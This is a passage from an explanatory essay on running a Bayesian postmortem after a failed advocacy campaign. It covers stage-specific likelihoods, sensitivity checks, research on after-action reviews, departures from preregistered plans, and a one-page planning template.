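The 46% in the last row is an average over three very different failures, weighted by how likely each one was.

Recording the stage at which the bill failed could change what the group does next. Suppose the group values the law at $8.5 million and could run the same campaign next year at the same odds. It should do so if it is more than 47% confident in the strategy. Given the recorded stage, it should stop if the bill died in committee, continue if the bill was vetoed, and regard the decision as close if the bill lost on the floor. A group that recorded only "failed" would stop in all three cases.

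Advocates can describe any defeat as progress, but this group's claim is more credible than most because it said beforehand which defeats would count against it. If the bill had died in committee, the same estimates would have lowered the group's confidence to 29%.

### When the stage estimates are wrong

The stage estimates are judgments, and some errors in them would remove most of the good news. The table shows the same events under different estimates.

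| What the group should have written | Odds multiplied by | Confidence after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimates | 1.92 | 66% |
| A 65% chance on the floor, not 50%, if the strategy doesn't work | 1.48 | 60% |
| An 80% chance in committee, not 50%, if the strategy doesn't work | 1.20 | 55% |
| Both of these changes | 0.92 | 48% |
| A 70% chance of signature, not 40%, if the strategy works | 0.96 | 49% |

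The second row shows a common mistake. A bill that clears committee without the coalition's help is probably popular for other reasons, so its chance on the floor should be higher than an average bill's. The third row would be right if the committee's chair had already promised to pass the bill, because the vote would then be no evidence about the group's strategy.

Across these rows, confidence after the veto ranges from 48% to 66%. The group can be fairly sure that the veto isn't strong evidence against the strategy, but its claim that the veto is evidence for the strategy depends on the estimates. The group can check some of these estimates against legislative records, which show how often similar bills without a coalition cleared committee and how often the governor vetoed them.

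The floor margin can also change the final confidence. The formula from the football coaching model would give a ratio of 1.87 instead of 1.40 for nine spare votes in the private count, and final confidence would be 72%. A single spare vote would give a ratio of 0.96 and a final confidence of 57%. The group has to replace the floor ratio with the margin ratio, because using both would count the same vote twice.

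Omitting a hypothesis can distort a postmortem more than getting a probability wrong. Legislators who expect a veto can vote for a popular bill that they don't want to become law. Suppose the group had given this explanation a 20% chance and split the rest equally between its original two hypotheses. If the explanation is right, the chances of clearing the three stages might be 80%, 70% and 5%. Two wins and a veto would raise confidence in the strategy only from 40% to 43%, while confidence in the new explanation would rise from 20% to 34%. The group could have included a test to distinguish between the explanations. If legislators were counting on a veto, some should have backed away when the governor's staff hinted that he might sign.

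### After the result

The reviewer should apply the written likelihoods before the group meets to discuss what happened. Participants in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments could revise their forecasts once they knew the result, but here the estimate is already written down and someone other than the forecaster does the arithmetic.

The group then compares its predictions with what happened, including the vote counts, the meetings held and the legislators who changed position. If these events were very unlikely under every hypothesis on the list, the list was probably missing the right hypothesis.

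Studies of debriefs, also called after-action reviews, suggest that this meeting is worth holding. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs, which lasted about 18 minutes on average, improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They describe the effect as a 25% improvement, but that figure matches a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group, not a 25% increase in output. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

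The benefit for an advocacy group is probably smaller. Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples came from real settings rather than simulations, and many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random. A medical team that debriefs after a simulated emergency can also try again the same week. A lobbying team can similarly review one week's vote count and try to improve the next, but it can't repeat a veto decision that way.

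The two meta-analyses differ on who should run the meeting. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found larger effects with a facilitator, though only two samples clearly lacked one. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies of Keiser and Arthur's work, reports that teams do better when they lead their own reviews. It also reports that the amount of structure makes little difference, but that objective records of the event help. A sensible compromise is for the outside reviewer to do the calculation and the team to run the discussion with the dated plan in front of it.

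The group should hold the same review after a win. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) compared two companies of Israeli soldiers learning to navigate without a map. After each exercise, every soldier reviewed it with a commander for about 15 minutes. One company discussed only what had gone wrong, while the other also discussed what had gone right and why. The second company improved faster over the following week, but the difference was only borderline significant, and the companies' overall scores didn't differ reliably. Only one company used each method, so some other difference between the companies could explain the result. The army refused to allow a group with no reviews, so the study can't show how much either kind helped.

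The group should keep lessons that nobody predicted on a separate list of conjectures. If staff look back at 20 features of the campaign that made no difference, and each independently has a 5% chance of seeming to explain the veto, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Someone may notice that the governor's staff kept asking about costs to small companies. Concern about those costs may be the real reason for the veto, but the group should test that explanation by writing it into the next plan as a hypothesis with its own predictions.

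The Opposing Force treats lessons the same way. Darling and colleagues report that its leaders expect most first-round lessons to be incomplete or wrong, and don't consider a lesson learned until units have applied it successfully. The commander picks only two or three lessons for the next battle. By contrast, a telecom company that Darling and colleagues studied kept adding steps and checks after its reviews, until the checks delayed its projects.

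### Sticking to the plan

Scientists often depart from their preregistrations. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans and found that only two had followed them completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals as they came out and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes badly enough to need a correction letter.

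Preregistration may help even when compliance is imperfect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and lung trials funded by a US health agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two of 25 did. Medical research also changed in other ways over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

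A group will sometimes have good reasons to depart from its plan. The reviewer should then report one figure from the original estimates and one from the revised estimates, and give the reason for the change. This lets donors see how much of the verdict depends on the revision.

An outside event can also make a result uninformative. Suppose a scandal forces the governor out after the floor vote, and the replacement vetoes every controversial bill. The veto is then about equally likely whether or not the strategy works, so the reviewer should ignore it and leave confidence at 69%. But groups may ignore only bad results. They can reduce this risk by listing beforehand the kinds of events that would void a stage, such as a change of governor, a new federal law or a major AI incident. For an event that isn't on the list, the reviewer can ask whether the group would also have ignored the result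 if the governor had signed the bill.

Opponents might learn something useful from the plan, especially the names of wavering legislators. The Opposing Force explains its methods to its opponents before exercises and still nearly always wins, but it fights on familiar ground against a new brigade every month. An advocacy group has less room for error, so it should give the reviewer a dated copy of the plan and otherwise keep it private until the result. It can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later receives the file can use it to check that nothing has changed. A group could still publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the most flattering one, so only the reviewer's copy should count.

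### A one-page version

A small group may not have time for a long document. Most of the benefit comes from entries that fit on one page.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Spend $600,000 on a coalition behind the bill |
| Rejected alternatives | Hire a lobbyist for $200,000, or wait a year |
| Chance of success | 15% with the campaign, 7.5% without it |
| Expected floor margin | Three spare votes if the strategy works, none if it doesn't, typically off by six |
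| Confidence in the strategy | 50% |
| Stage odds if it works | 80%, 70%, 40% |
| Stage odds if it doesn't | 50%, 50%, 30% |
| Other explanation to watch for | Legislators vote yes because they expect a veto |
| Stop if | The bill dies in committee, or too few undecided legislators have met a coalition member by April 1 |
| Events that void a stage | New governor, new federal law, major AI incident |
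| Reviewer and dates | A named outsider, two weeks after the governor's decision and a year later |
| Fill in afterwards | New confidence, predictions that missed, conjectures for the next plan |

An hour for a premortem, an hour to fill in the page and a 20-minute review after each stage would take about three hours in meetings, which is little time for a $600,000 decision. A group that can't spare that time should at least write down its confidence in the strategy, the two rows of stage odds and the review date, because these are the hardest to reconstruct honestly once everyone knows the result.
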